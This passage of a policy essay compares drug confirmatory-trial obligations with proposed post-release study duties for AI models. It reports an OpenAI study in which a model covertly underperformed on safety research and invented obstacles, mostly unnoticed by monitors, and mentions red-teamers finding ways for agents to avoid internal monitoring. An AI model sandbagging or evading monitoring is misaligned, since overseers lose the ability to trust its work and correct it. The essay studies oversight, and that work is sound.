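Approval makes recruitment harder, because patients can then get the drug from a doctor without risking the placebo. Patients already in the comparison group also gain a reason to leave.

Suppose a trial needs 600 patients and recruits 25 a month before approval but only five a month afterwards. If approval comes when 150 patients have enrolled, recruiting the rest takes another 90 months, compared with 30 months if 450 have enrolled. This example shows why the FDA, in its draft, asks for all or a large part of enrolment to be completed before approval when the trial covers the same patients as the approval. In the rule for weighing early release, slow recruitment increases D, the delay during which a bad product stays on sale.

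Companies can also protect a trial by testing the drug at an earlier stage of the disease, where the approval does not yet apply. Or they can run a single trial, with an early analysis of the surrogate to support accelerated approval and a later analysis of survival to confirm the benefit. The patients in that trial are already in their groups by the time the drug goes on sale. The FDA also wants companies to recruit American patients early, because approval gives those patients access to the drug outside the trial.

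FDA says trials already in progress at approval are more likely to confirm a benefit on time. Part of that may be due to differences between companies, because a well-funded firm with a promising drug is more likely to start its trial early. But the recruitment problem is a direct reason to expect starting early to help.

### The equivalent for an AI model

An AI developer can enrol people in a study far faster than a drug company can, because its software can randomly assign a million users to two versions of a product in an afternoon. But once a model is widely available, the developer will struggle to find people who don't use it.

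METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has run into this problem. In a 2025 study, it randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each of 246 coding tasks from 16 experienced programmers. The programmers took 19% longer with the tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. When METR tried to continue the research with newer tools, many programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Like patients who can get a drug from their doctor, they had little reason to accept a chance of going without. The remaining tasks no longer represented their work, so the comparison became unreliable.

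An AI study should therefore need more than a published plan to count as "under way". Before general release, the developer should have assigned people to groups, measured them once, and arranged for the comparison group to wait for access. It should also have shown on a small group that the data collection works, and given outside researchers the access and money to finish the study if the developer loses interest. These steps take weeks or months, so a developer would have little excuse for putting them off.

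The table sets out two hypothetical obligations. The AI example concerns the gradual loss of skills.

| Part | Cancer drug | AI coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do patients live longer on the drug than on standard care? | Does a year of daily use make junior programmers worse at finding faults without it? |
| Endpoint | Time until death from any cause | Score on a supervised test without AI, marked by people who do not know who had access |
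| Comparison group | Patients randomly assigned to standard care | Teams randomly assigned to receive the assistant a year later |
| Size | About 380 deaths | About 570 people in each group |
| Milestones | Protocol agreed, sites open and most patients enrolled before approval | Teams assigned and first test complete before release; second test at six months |
| Due date | Three years after approval | Fifteen months after release |

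The endpoint has to measure what people can do alone, since their work with the assistant might improve while their own ability declines. Budzyń and colleagues measured this in a 2025 study of doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Doctors working without AI found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of procedures before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The fall is worrying, but the study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of it.

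The AI example starts with about 390 people per group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a small effect of a fifth of a standard deviation. Members of a team resemble one another, so each adds less information than someone from a different team would. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.05 between teammates, the study needs 45% more people, or about 570 per group.

Competing products could greatly increase the number of people the study needs. If 90% of the first group used an assistant of some kind and 60% of the comparison group used a rival product, the groups' usage rates would differ by only 30 percentage points. The measured effect would shrink to about 30% of its true size, and the study would need about 11 times as many people, or 6,300 per group. Employers can reduce this problem by agreeing to keep competing products off work computers for the year, but a study of the general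 public would have no such control.

### Four kinds of evidence from real use

Developers and regulators can gather evidence after release in several ways, and only some of them involve a comparison.

| Method | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | That a harm occurred, and sometimes how | How common the harm is, or that it is absent |
| Usage monitoring | What people do with the model, and how often it makes recognisable mistakes | What happens after the conversation, or what would have happened without the model |
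| Staged release with a comparison group | Whether earlier access changed something measurable over weeks or months | Slow effects, very rare harms, or most harms to people outside the groups |
| Field experiment | Whether use changed people's skills, work or health, measured directly | Very rare harms, or effects on people very unlike the participants |

Incident reports cost little to collect and can reveal a danger that nobody thought to test for, but they depend on someone noticing the harm and knowing that AI was involved. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) describes how the relevant information is scattered. Developers and cloud companies know which businesses use a model, application providers can see how customers use it, and the people affected may know only that something went wrong. A job applicant may never learn that software rejected the application. Reporting laws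 do not solve this, since they cover only the harms a developer hears about.

Usage monitoring covers many more cases, but it mostly stops when the conversation ends. A developer can see that its model gave wrong tax advice but may not learn whether the user followed it. Closer monitoring would also intrude on private conversations. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of people's chats would limit political freedom, and they mention arguments for confining usage monitoring to high-risk industries and businesses that deploy autonomous agents.

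In a staged release, the developer chooses at random who gets the model first and compares them with those still waiting. Without random choice, the first users are likely to be enthusiasts, and any difference between the groups might come from the users rather than the model. The method suits effects that appear quickly, such as a rise in complaints or in time spent online. It works badly when the effects reach the people still waiting. If early users send more fraudulent emails, the victims may be in either group or in neither. Randomly assigning whole towns or companies instead of individuals helps with local effects, but not with attacks made over the internet.

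Field experiments differ mainly in that researchers recruit people or workplaces and test the outcome directly, as in the programming example, instead of relying on the product's own records. These experiments are slower and more expensive, and people who volunteer for a year-long study may be unusual, but there is no good substitute for them when the harm is something like skill loss.

### What the British trials of medical AI found

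The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's regulator, has been trying some of these methods in AI Airlock, its programme with developers of medical AI. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers seven products. One of them, TORTUS, listens to medical consultations and drafts the notes. Its developer tested two safeguards in a virtual environment and then in a shadow run, in which the software processed real consultations alongside normal work.

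The safeguard that removed invented content worked in both the virtual tests and real use. The other, the Context Guardrail, was meant to stop users from manipulating the software into going beyond its purpose. It significantly reduced such behaviour in the virtual tests but had no significant effect in real use, because real users were not trying to manipulate the software. The virtual tests had measured protection against deliberate manipulation, but the software more commonly went beyond its purpose during ordinary consultations. The developer detected possible content outside the product's purpose in about 39% of real notes without active guardrails and 20% with them.

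Shadow running is a useful step between a laboratory test and release, since it provides real inputs at little risk to patients. But it cannot show how doctors behave when they rely on the notes. TORTUS achieved a precision of 0.989 in real use, and participants in the programme's workshops warned that users may check less carefully as they come to trust a product. If they do, a study covering only the first month could overstate how many errors doctors catch. The MHRA discusses tracking how long users spend on review and how much they edit, although a shorter review might also mean they have become more efficient.

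The programme also showed why an obligation has to specify in advance how large a change would matter. Octopath, which looks for cancer in images of tissue, found about 91% of the relevant cases, but the figure varied noticeably from week to week as the mix of patients changed. Some of that variation would be statistically detectable but make no difference to care. A tool can also do well on average and badly for some patients. This might be true of DeepX AI, a skin cancer tool, because it had few British images of darker skin to learn from. A study of such a tool needs enough people in each group that matters, which can make it several times larger.

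Seven products and a set of workshops are a small basis for general rules, and medical AI has a narrower purpose than a frontier model. But a test environment is likely to leave out more when a system has a wider range of uses.

### Calculations for rare harms

Comparisons between groups lose statistical power as harms become rarer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.2% of users, a study needs about 43,000 people in each group. To detect a rise from one in 10 million to two in 10 million, it needs about 235 million in each. Developers therefore tend to rely on the absence of failures in tests or user reports, which is weaker evidence than it looks.

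Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which equals 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. That is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because at any higher rate, seeing no failures would have been less than 5% likely. For any large number of tests with no failures, the upper bound is about 3 divided by the number of tests.

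A failure rate of three in 10,000 would mean 300,000 failures in a billion similar uses. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the tests cannot show that. To lower the bound to one in 10 million, the developer would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

Suppose the released model causes a harm once in every 10 million uses, and people report 1% of those harms. A billion uses then produce 100 harms and, on average, one report. The probability that the developer receives no reports, even after 100 people have been harmed, is e⁻¹, or 37%. A 95% chance of at least one report would require about three billion uses, by which time about 300 people would have been harmed.

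These calculations rest on assumptions that real use often breaks:

- **Independence of tests:** ten thousand rewordings of 50 basic questions may contain little more information than the 50 questions, for which the upper bound would be about 6%.
- **Similarity to real use:** a clean series of ordinary requests provides no bound for an attacker who searches for the one request that works. Once someone publishes it, thousands of people can repeat it.
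- **Detection:** if the automated grader misses half of all failures, the bound doubles. Some failures may be of a kind that it always misses, and then the test gives no bound at all.
- **Independence of reports:** suppose that the 100 harms came from ten linked episodes, and that people reported each whole episode 1% of the time. The chance of hearing nothing would rise from 37% to about 90%.
- **A known reporting rate:** nobody can work back from reports to harms without one, and it may change. A news story can multiply the reports while the harm stays the same.

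A regulator can reduce the last problem by surveying a random sample of users. If 20 of 2,000 users surveyed had suffered a certain harm and two of those 20 had reported it, the estimated reporting rate would be 10%, though very uncertain with so few cases. The method works for common harms such as bad financial advice, but not for one-in-10-million events, because a sample of 2,000 would almost certainly contain none.

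### Harms that are hard to trace

Even when harm is obvious, investigators may be unable to tell which model contributed to it. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, and many are thought to involve AI.

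Suppose a developer had released a model provisionally in September and had to study the model's effect on cyberattacks. It could have learned very little from the national figures. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. An open model running on an attacker's own computer leaves no record with its developer, and resold access hides who is using the model. The attacks were faster and cheaper versions of familiar kinds, so their methods did not show which model had been used. Several developers released new models that autumn, and no comparable country went without them.

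The developer could still search its records for known attack patterns and compare what it finds with evidence from victims' systems. A match would show that its model was used in the attack. Finding no match would be much less informative, because a careful attacker can divide the work into harmless-looking requests or spread it across several models. A better study of this harm would measure how much the model helps a skilled person in a controlled setting, preferably before release.

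Monitoring can also fail when the developer has complete records. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes how its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had noticed it abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as capabilities research. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

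A monitor that reads one piece of work at a time can't easily tell deliberate underperformance from an honest failure, since capable models also fail at hard tasks. The difference became clear only when OpenAI compared the two versions of the same tasks. A confirmatory study for AI could include such comparisons by regularly giving the model pairs of tasks that differ only in a detail that should not affect the quality of the work. These comparisons would detect only the differences that someone had thought to test, so the staff who noticed something odd were also essential.

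### When the model changes before the study ends

A drug stays the same during the years its trials take. The FDA puts the median time from accelerated approval to confirmed benefit in cancer at about three years, and Marcal gives an average of about four years for the change from conditional to standard authorisation in Europe.

Few AI models last that long. GPT-4 was available in ChatGPT for about 25 months, from March 2023 to April 2025. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus after 22 months, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for software developers after less than five months. A model's time as its maker's leading product is usually even shorter. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 to GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November.

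Whether a study's results still apply after its model is replaced depends on what it measured. People probably lose skills by handing work to a capable assistant, whichever version it is, so a year of evidence on one model should help predict the effect of the next. Results on dangerous abilities may not carry over, because a new version may succeed where the old one failed. Behavioural tendencies can change just as abruptly. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap between safety research and other work, so a reviewer who relied on that result would have been wrong to expect the same of GPT-6 Astra.

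Medical regulators are working on a formal way to handle such changes. In a predetermined change control plan, a developer lists in advance the changes it may make and how it will check each one. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* records the views of specialists who discussed these plans in February 2026. They thought a plan could usually cover small changes to a model's instructions, but in most cases would not cover a new version of the underlying model. They also agreed that many small updates can add up to a significant change, even if none would matter alone.

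The size of a technical change is a poor guide to its importance. Removing a doctor's check on the output may require no change to the model, but it can alter the risk more than retraining would. Participants in the MHRA workshop felt that a developer should not use such a plan for any change whose effects it cannot monitor. For frontier models, this restriction would exclude many updates whose effects appear only in rare or hidden uses.

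Drug companies face a milder form of this problem when they change how they manufacture a medicine. They compare the old and new products in the laboratory and run another trial if the differences might affect patients. An AI developer could similarly give the old and new versions of its system the same tests and real requests, then randomly divide users between them for a few weeks. The obligation should state beforehand how large a difference would require a new study. The developer would also have to keep the old version running long enough to make the comparison.

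A reviewer can give the old evidence partial weight. Suppose three million independent uses of the old version produced no failures, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at about one in a million. If the reviewer counts each of those uses as a tenth of a use of the new version, the total falls to 300,000 and the bound rises to one in 100,000. No formula gives the right fraction. A developer could argue for a higher one if its earlier results had carried over well from one version to the next. A new training method or a large jump in ability would justify giving the old evidence no weight.

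To detect slow harms, the study should follow people across model versions rather than track a single version. Some medical trials already add and drop treatments while they run, and an AI study could similarly accommodate new versions by recording which one each person used and when. The developer's duty to finish the study would then have to continue after it replaced the model. Otherwise, it could escape an unfavourable result by retiring the old version shortly before the report was due.

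## Getting the promised studies finished

A well-designed obligation achieves nothing if the company never completes the study. Companies miss their deadlines in different ways, which published counts often mix together. Some deliver results late, some persuade the regulator to change the study or move the date, some are still recruiting patients when the deadline passes, and some never begin. A study can also be unfinished without being late, for example if it isn't due until 2028.

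### The American record

The most detailed count covers accelerated approvals from January 2012 to July 2021. Anjali Deshmukh and colleagues identified 177 required follow-up trials for 140 uses of drugs and checked their status in September 2021, according to HCPLive's *Follow-Up Trials for Accelerated Approval Drugs Often Miss FDA Deadline*. Of the 100 trials that companies had finished or should have finished by then, 54 were late.

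| Status in September 2021 | Trials |
|---|---|
| Finished by the deadline | 46 |
| Finished late, by a median of one year | 27 |
| Overdue and still unfinished, by a median of 1.8 years so far | 24 |
| Company gave up the drug's use after the deadline | 3 |
| Not yet due | 77 |

Companies had already told the FDA that 14 of the 77 trials not yet due would be delayed. Among the trials already due, 46% of those for cancer drugs were late, compared with 93% of those for other drugs, though there were only about 16 trials in the second group. The FDA's data do not show why any trial was late.

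Other counts cover only studies that were unfinished on a particular date. In 2022, the HHS inspector general found that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had trials past their original completion date, as Kaltenboeck and colleagues report. In January 2026, for *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, Dardouri and DiStefano searched the FDA's public database for trials that were originally due before the end of 2025 but were still listed as "ongoing" or "delayed". They found 24, 20 of them for cancer drugs. The median delay was 4.6 months, but seven trials were more than a year late, one of them by 59 months.

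The 35 counts drugs and the 24 counts required studies, so the fall is encouraging but does not compare like with like. Dardouri and DiStefano do not give the total number of outstanding studies, so readers cannot turn the 24 into a rate. They did estimate how many Americans the uncertainty might affect. About 334 patients would be eligible for one overdue drug, a treatment for a rare sarcoma, and around 35,000 for another, the lung cancer drug adagrasib.

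In 2022, before Congress passed FDORA, the American public radio network NPR analysed 30 years of federal records and found that 50 of the outstanding confirmatory studies, or 42%, had begun more than a year after approval or had not begun at all. Nineteen had still not begun at least three years after approval, and four of those had not begun after more than ten years. An FDA official told NPR that only around 10% of accelerated approvals still lacked confirmatory evidence after five years.

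Both figures can be right. A two-year trial leaves the outstanding group sooner than a ten-year trial, so any snapshot of outstanding studies overrepresents slow ones. The official's figure is calculated over all approvals, so it is better for judging how the pathway usually works, while NPR's count is better for finding the worst cases.

The FDA also orders studies after ordinary approvals, often to investigate a possible harm. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026), a KFF Health News investigation, describes one such study, for Tavneos, a drug for a group of rare autoimmune diseases. Agency experts had argued against approval, partly because the safety data were limited. The FDA approved the drug in 2021 and required a safety study of 300 patients. By autumn 2025, the company had enrolled 21. Meanwhile, the FDA had identified dozens of cases in which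 the drug had possibly or probably caused liver damage, one of the harms the study was meant to measure.

Hilzenrath found hundreds of such studies behind schedule. The total also covers medical devices and ordinary drug approvals, so it does not show how well accelerated approval works. But Tavneos resembles the AI problem more closely than most cancer drugs do, because the unanswered question was about harm, and patients suffered that harm while the study made almost no progress.

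RAPS reports on a study with better results. Among drugs that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2023, companies had completed 76 of 88 required or agreed follow-up trials by the end of 2023, though some may have finished late. Companies had published 94% of the completed efficacy trials but only 75% of the completed safety trials.

Official totals also need careful reading. FDA's *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* tracks 1,636 studies of all kinds that were open in September 2007, and 98% of them are now closed. At the agency's drug centre, however, more than a quarter of the closed studies (406 of 1,525) were "released", meaning that the FDA freed the company from a requirement it had not met. A release can be sensible when newer research has made a study pointless or when nobody can carry it out.

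### European deadlines that move

Two counts of late study results in Europe, covering roughly the same decade, appear to contradict each other. *Postauthorization Changes to Specific Obligations of Conditionally Authorized Medicines* followed 69 obligations for 26 medicines conditionally authorised between 2006 and 2016, and found that companies submitted the data late for 55% of the obligations. In the EMA's own ten-year review, to June 2016, Marcal counts only four late results among 57, where "late" means more than a month after the due date.

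Much of the difference probably comes from extended deadlines. The EMA extended the deadline for 17 of those 57 obligations, and a company that met its new date counted as on time. But even if every extension counts as a delay, at most 21 of the 57, or 37%, were late. The rest of the gap may come from results that arrived less than a month late, which the EMA did not count as late, and from differences between the two samples. A regulator that wants to know how well companies keep their promises should therefore keep the original due date on record even when it grants an extension.

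Replacing a promised study with a weaker one can be a bigger loss than finishing it late. When recruitment was slow for a trial of the HIV drug Intelence, the EMA let the company replace it with a retrospective study of existing patient records. For Diacomit, an epilepsy drug, an observational study replaced a randomised placebo-controlled trial after the group running the trial broke up. In both cases the company could meet its obligation with weaker evidence than the EMA had first requested. Such major changes of scope were uncommon, with only three among 83 obligations.

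The newest European figures, from *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* (Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues, 2026), cover 26 cancer drugs followed until 31 March 2025. By then, ten had converted to standard authorisation, two had left the market and 14 were still conditional. Ten of those 14 could not yet be counted as failures because their last obligation was not yet due, in one case until December 2028. The other four had passed the last due date in the researchers' list. One of them, the breast cancer drug trastuzumab deruxtecan, was still conditional three years after that date.

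Completion also depends on what the regulator asked for. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* compares the American and European obligations for brentuximab vedotin, a lymphoma drug. The FDA considered its requirements fulfilled after one of the randomised trials it had ordered, while in Europe the drug remained conditional because other studies were running two to five years late. One of the European studies had no comparison group and needed patients with a rare form of lymphoma. Comparing only the dates would therefore be a misleading way to judge how diligent the company was in each place.

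### Whether studies are getting faster

American cancer drugs now appear to convert from accelerated to full approval much sooner. The average time to conversion fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024. Part of this improvement may be real, but the average leaves out drugs that have not yet converted, so it can fall even when nothing has improved.

Suppose ten drugs receive approval on the same day and convert to full approval after 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10 years. Ten newer drugs will take the same amounts of time to convert, but they were approved only three years ago.

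| | Converted so far | Average time among converted drugs | Share converted within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older drugs, after 12 years | 10 of 10 | 4.2 years | 50% |
| Newer drugs, after three years | 5 of 10 | 1.8 years | 50% |

The average falls by more than half, although the newer drugs are no faster. The last column avoids this problem because it keeps every drug in the denominator and gives both groups the same amount of time. Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier method, a more refined version of this idea that keeps each unfinished drug in the calculation until the researchers last checked it. By this method, the median European cancer drug took 4.46 years to convert or leave the market.

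There is some reason to think the improvement is real. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues found in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* that American cancer drugs took a median of 2.8 years to convert to full approval if their confirmatory trial was running when they were first approved, and 5.6 years if it was not. Companies that start their trials earlier should finish earlier. But FDORA, which lets the FDA insist on an early start, applied only to the last two years of the period, and many approvals from those years are too recent to judge. A fair test would compare approvals granted before and after the law by the share that companies resolved within five years.

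### Why companies finish late

A company can go on selling an unconfirmed drug, so a late study may be worth more to it than a punctual one. The following calculation compares what the company gains and loses by delaying its study for a month:

- Gain from delay = q × S
- Cost of delay = (1 − q) × C + F

Here q is the chance that the study will fail and end the approval, S is the monthly profit the company would then lose, C is the extra monthly profit that full approval would bring, and F is the expected penalty for a month's delay. Suppose S is $20 million, C is $5 million and there is no penalty. The company then gains from delay whenever it thinks the chance of failure is above 20%. At a 50% chance, the expected penalty would have to exceed $7.5 million a month to remove the incentive to delay. At 90%, it would have to exceed $17.5 million, which is almost the drug's entire monthly profit.

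The incentive to delay is therefore strongest for the products that most need a prompt study. The calculation leaves out the cost of the trial, which is another reason to postpone it. It also leaves out the damage a long delay may do to the company's reputation. The calculation does not prove that any particular company has stalled on purpose.

Proamatine, a drug for people whose blood pressure drops when they stand up, shows how long a drug can be sold while its promised studies remain unfinished. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 1996 and gave its maker, Shire, four years to complete the confirmatory studies. By 2008 the drug had earned nearly $238 million and Shire still had not completed them, according to NPR. In 2010 it became the first drug whose accelerated approval the FDA proposed to end over unfinished studies. NPR also asked GoodRx, a drug-discount company, to compare prices,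 and found that drugs with accelerated approval had 26% more price increases over ten years than other medicines.

Difficulty recruiting patients is the second main cause of delay, and it can hold up even a company that is trying to finish. The EMA extended one deadline for brentuximab vedotin by five years because the disease was rare and patients could already get the drug on prescription. The extension for Caprelsa, a thyroid cancer drug, was almost as long.

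Regulators have rarely used their penalties. Deshmukh and colleagues concluded that manufacturers face few consequences for delays, and European fines have been just as rare. FDORA gave the FDA better tools, but the agency still has to decide to use them against a drug that patients take and may believe in. Rachel Sherman, a former senior FDA official, told NPR that the longer a drug stays on sale without a confirmatory trial, the less likely it is that anyone will ever establish its benefit.

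Regulators also cause some of the delay. NPR found 13 drugs whose confirmatory studies had finished more than a year earlier but which the FDA had neither converted to full approval nor removed. When the FDA first reviewed its backlog of studies from before 2007, 565 of the drug centre's 1,551 studies had a submitted final report and were waiting for the agency to close them. Regulators need a deadline to match the company's, or the results may sit unread.

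### Delay as a warning

If companies are quickest to finish the studies they expect to succeed, a late study is evidence about the product. Tibau and colleagues found this pattern in the 102 cancer approvals granted between 1992 and 2022 that the FDA had converted to regular approval by August 2024.

| What the researchers compared | Median years to conversion if yes | Median years if no |
|---|---|---|
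| The confirmatory trial showed longer survival | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| The confirmatory trial showed better quality of life | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| The drug had the FDA's most serious safety warning at approval | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| The first trial showed only a low benefit | 3.8 | 2.4 |

Naci and colleagues' Medicare data showed a similar difference between drugs that lengthened life and drugs that did not.

Deliberate delay is only one possible explanation. A drug with a large effect produces a clear result sooner, so its trial may stop early, while the trial of a weak drug has to run longer to detect an effect. Doctors may also be keener to enrol patients in a trial of a promising drug. Some of the differences could be due to differences between diseases or to chance, since the researchers made many comparisons without adjusting for their number. They also left out 34 approvals that were still unresolved.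 But a doctor or regulator can still learn something from a delay without knowing the reason for it.

How much a late study should lower confidence in a product depends on how often studies run late for good and bad products. Suppose that 70% of products are good, and that studies are seriously late for 20% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. Out of 100 products, 14 good ones and 18 bad ones will have late studies. The chance that a product with a late study is good is therefore 14 out of 32, or 44%, down from 70% before the delay was known. These rates are invented, and real ones would differ between a common cancer and a disease with 100 known patients, where nearly every trial is slow.

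A regulator should ask more of a company when it requests an extension than when it first applied. In practice, an extension usually keeps the original terms, as if the estimate made at approval still held.

### What AI developers have promised and delivered

No comparable completion rate exists for AI developers. Calculating one would require a list of promised studies with their original due dates, and developers have promised very few such studies. Most of their commitments concern documents they publish at or before release, such as a report on a model's safety tests. Their record on those documents gives some indication of how they treat promises that nobody enforces.

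In 2023, leading developers promised the White House they would publish reports on all significant new models. Four releases from 2025 show how this worked in practice.

| Product | Release | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February | 25 February | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April | 22 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None | n/a |
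| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | 42 days |

These cases drew criticism, so we cannot tell from them how often reports are late. Many other models came with a report on the day of release. Google described its March release as experimental, and OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and did not need a separate report. Each company decided for itself when its promise applied. A drug company cannot, because the FDA writes the requirement and the date into the approval.

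A delay of a few weeks in publishing a safety report matters, even though the delays in the drug record run to years. The drug studies still had to be finished, whereas the tests in a safety report should already be complete when the developer decides to release the model. A model can also gain millions of users in three weeks. In California, SB 53 now makes such a delay illegal for the largest developers.

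xAI supplies the closest parallel to a missed drug deadline. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, it and 15 other companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025. xAI published a draft that month and said that it would produce a revised version within three months. It published the revision in August, more than three months late, and suffered no formal penalty.

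*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their 2023 promises. OpenAI came first with 83%, while the average was little more than half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft. A company with a low score may have done the work without disclosing it, which is plausible for security measures. But a company that promised evidence has not delivered it if nobody outside the company can see it.

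Newer commitments are no easier to check. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). Without deadlines, nobody can say that a signatory is late, and a signatory that skips a test can argue that the test wasn't appropriate.

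### Public trackers

The easiest way to improve on this is a public list of the studies each developer still has to finish. Most of the American figures above exist because the FDA publishes the status of required studies. Dardouri and DiStefano needed no special access to find the 24 overdue trials, and journalists at NPR and KFF Health News could run their own analyses.

Regular public reporting may also speed up the studies. In 2007 Congress ordered the FDA to review its backlog every year and report the results. At the first review, 256 of the drug centre's 1,551 studies were closed, and by the sixth the number closed had risen to 1,255. Many of them would have closed anyway as trials finished, and there was no comparison group without annual reports. But the early reviews found studies that were missing from the FDA's database or had no known status, so they at least helped the agency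 identify which studies were outstanding.

For AI, each entry in the list should give the open question, the study, the original due date and every later date, with the reason for each change. It should separate studies that have not begun from those in progress, and results submitted from results accepted. It should also record when a regulator releases a developer from a duty, so that nobody mistakes the release for completion. These details would settle most disputes like the earlier one that RAPS describes. Outside researchers calculated that 20% of studies dating from 2009 and 2010 had not started after five or six years, and FDA officials objected that the figure combined required studies with voluntary ones and did not account for justifiable delays.

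A tracker of promised studies helps only if someone acts on it. The FDA's database listed Tavneos's safety study as delayed, but the study remained 279 patients short of its enrolment target.

### Embedded evaluators

A tracker also depends on accurate reports, and a developer might describe a stalled study as "ongoing" for a year. Outside evaluators working inside the company could check these reports. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees' and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

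OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

There is some evidence that this kind of access works. Before these agreements, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. They could hardly have found these gaps by reading only the company's published documents. OpenAI now monitors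 every reinforcement learning run for its most capable models.

An embedded evaluator could confirm that a promised study has a comparison group, that data are arriving and that the developer has not quietly changed the endpoint. This would be much better than the 180-day reports that drug companies write about themselves. It would matter most when a study is going badly, because the evaluator could see the enrolment figures before the deadline passed.

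The comparison with bank examiners exaggerates the evaluators' power. A bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change, and the bank cannot send the examiner away. METR's staff are at Anthropic by agreement, and neither they nor OpenAI's assessors can impose a deadline or a penalty. A right to request delays is also awkward when the report is about a delay. A legislator could fix much of this by requiring access, making evaluators report missed milestones to the regulator, and limiting redactions to security and personal information.

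### Automatic expiry

If permission expires automatically when a study is late, the regulator does not have to start a case or prove that the product is harmful. Conditional drug approvals in Europe expire every year, but the required studies still run late because a company can renew by showing progress on them. Expiry enforces a deadline only if renewal depends on the study's results.

A strict rule is hard to apply to a medicine, because patients would lose a drug that may be helping them. It would be easier to apply to many AI models, because users could usually switch to an older model or a competitor's. Some users, such as a hospital or factory that has built its systems around one model, could not switch quickly and would need notice and time.

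Because AI models are replaced quickly, the expiry of an approval may be a weak penalty for a late study. If a developer replaces a model after 18 months and owes a study of it after 15, expiry would cost the developer at most three months of sales. If the study were due after 24 months, expiry would cost nothing, because the model would already be off the market. The penalty therefore has to apply to the developer's next product. A regulator could keep a successor out of general use until the developer delivered the overdue study of the earlier model, at least where the unanswered question applied to both.

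### Escalating limits

Regulators hesitate to impose a penalty that hurts users more than the company, so a series of smaller steps may be a more believable threat than a single large one. The table applies this to the hypothetical coding assistant whose developer has to find out whether a year of use weakens junior programmers' skills.

| Missed milestone | Automatic consequence |
|---|---|
| Teams not assigned or first test not complete before release | No general release |
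| Second test more than two months late | No sales to new employers |
| Final report late | No successor into general use without the regulator's consent |
| Final report six months late | Permission to sell the assistant to employers ends, after three months' notice |

In the calculation of the incentive to delay, F has to grow with the profit at stake. A ban on new customers meets this requirement because it costs a company more when the product is selling well, whereas a fixed fine may be too small for a large company. The maximum fine in the July text of the FRONTIER Act, $1 million a day, would over a year come to about 7% of the revenue of the smallest company it applied to, and much less for the biggest.

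The limits should take effect unless the developer obtains an extension, so that the developer does not get more time just because the regulator fails to act. The regulator would still need to grant some extensions, for example when an employer taking part in the study goes bankrupt. It should publish the reason for each extension and the new date, and could require an embedded evaluator to confirm the facts. A second extension should be harder to get, since the case for the product has weakened in the meantime.

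Any strict deadline also tempts developers to meet it with a poor study, so a milestone should count as met only if the study still has the design the developer agreed to at release.

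## Judging a failed or unclear result

A company and a regulator can disagree about what a study shows even when it finishes on time and follows its original design. Drug companies seldom accept that a disappointing trial means their product does not work, and occasionally they are right. These disputes are much easier to settle if both sides agreed beforehand what result would count as a failure.

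### ESSENCE and the excluded patients

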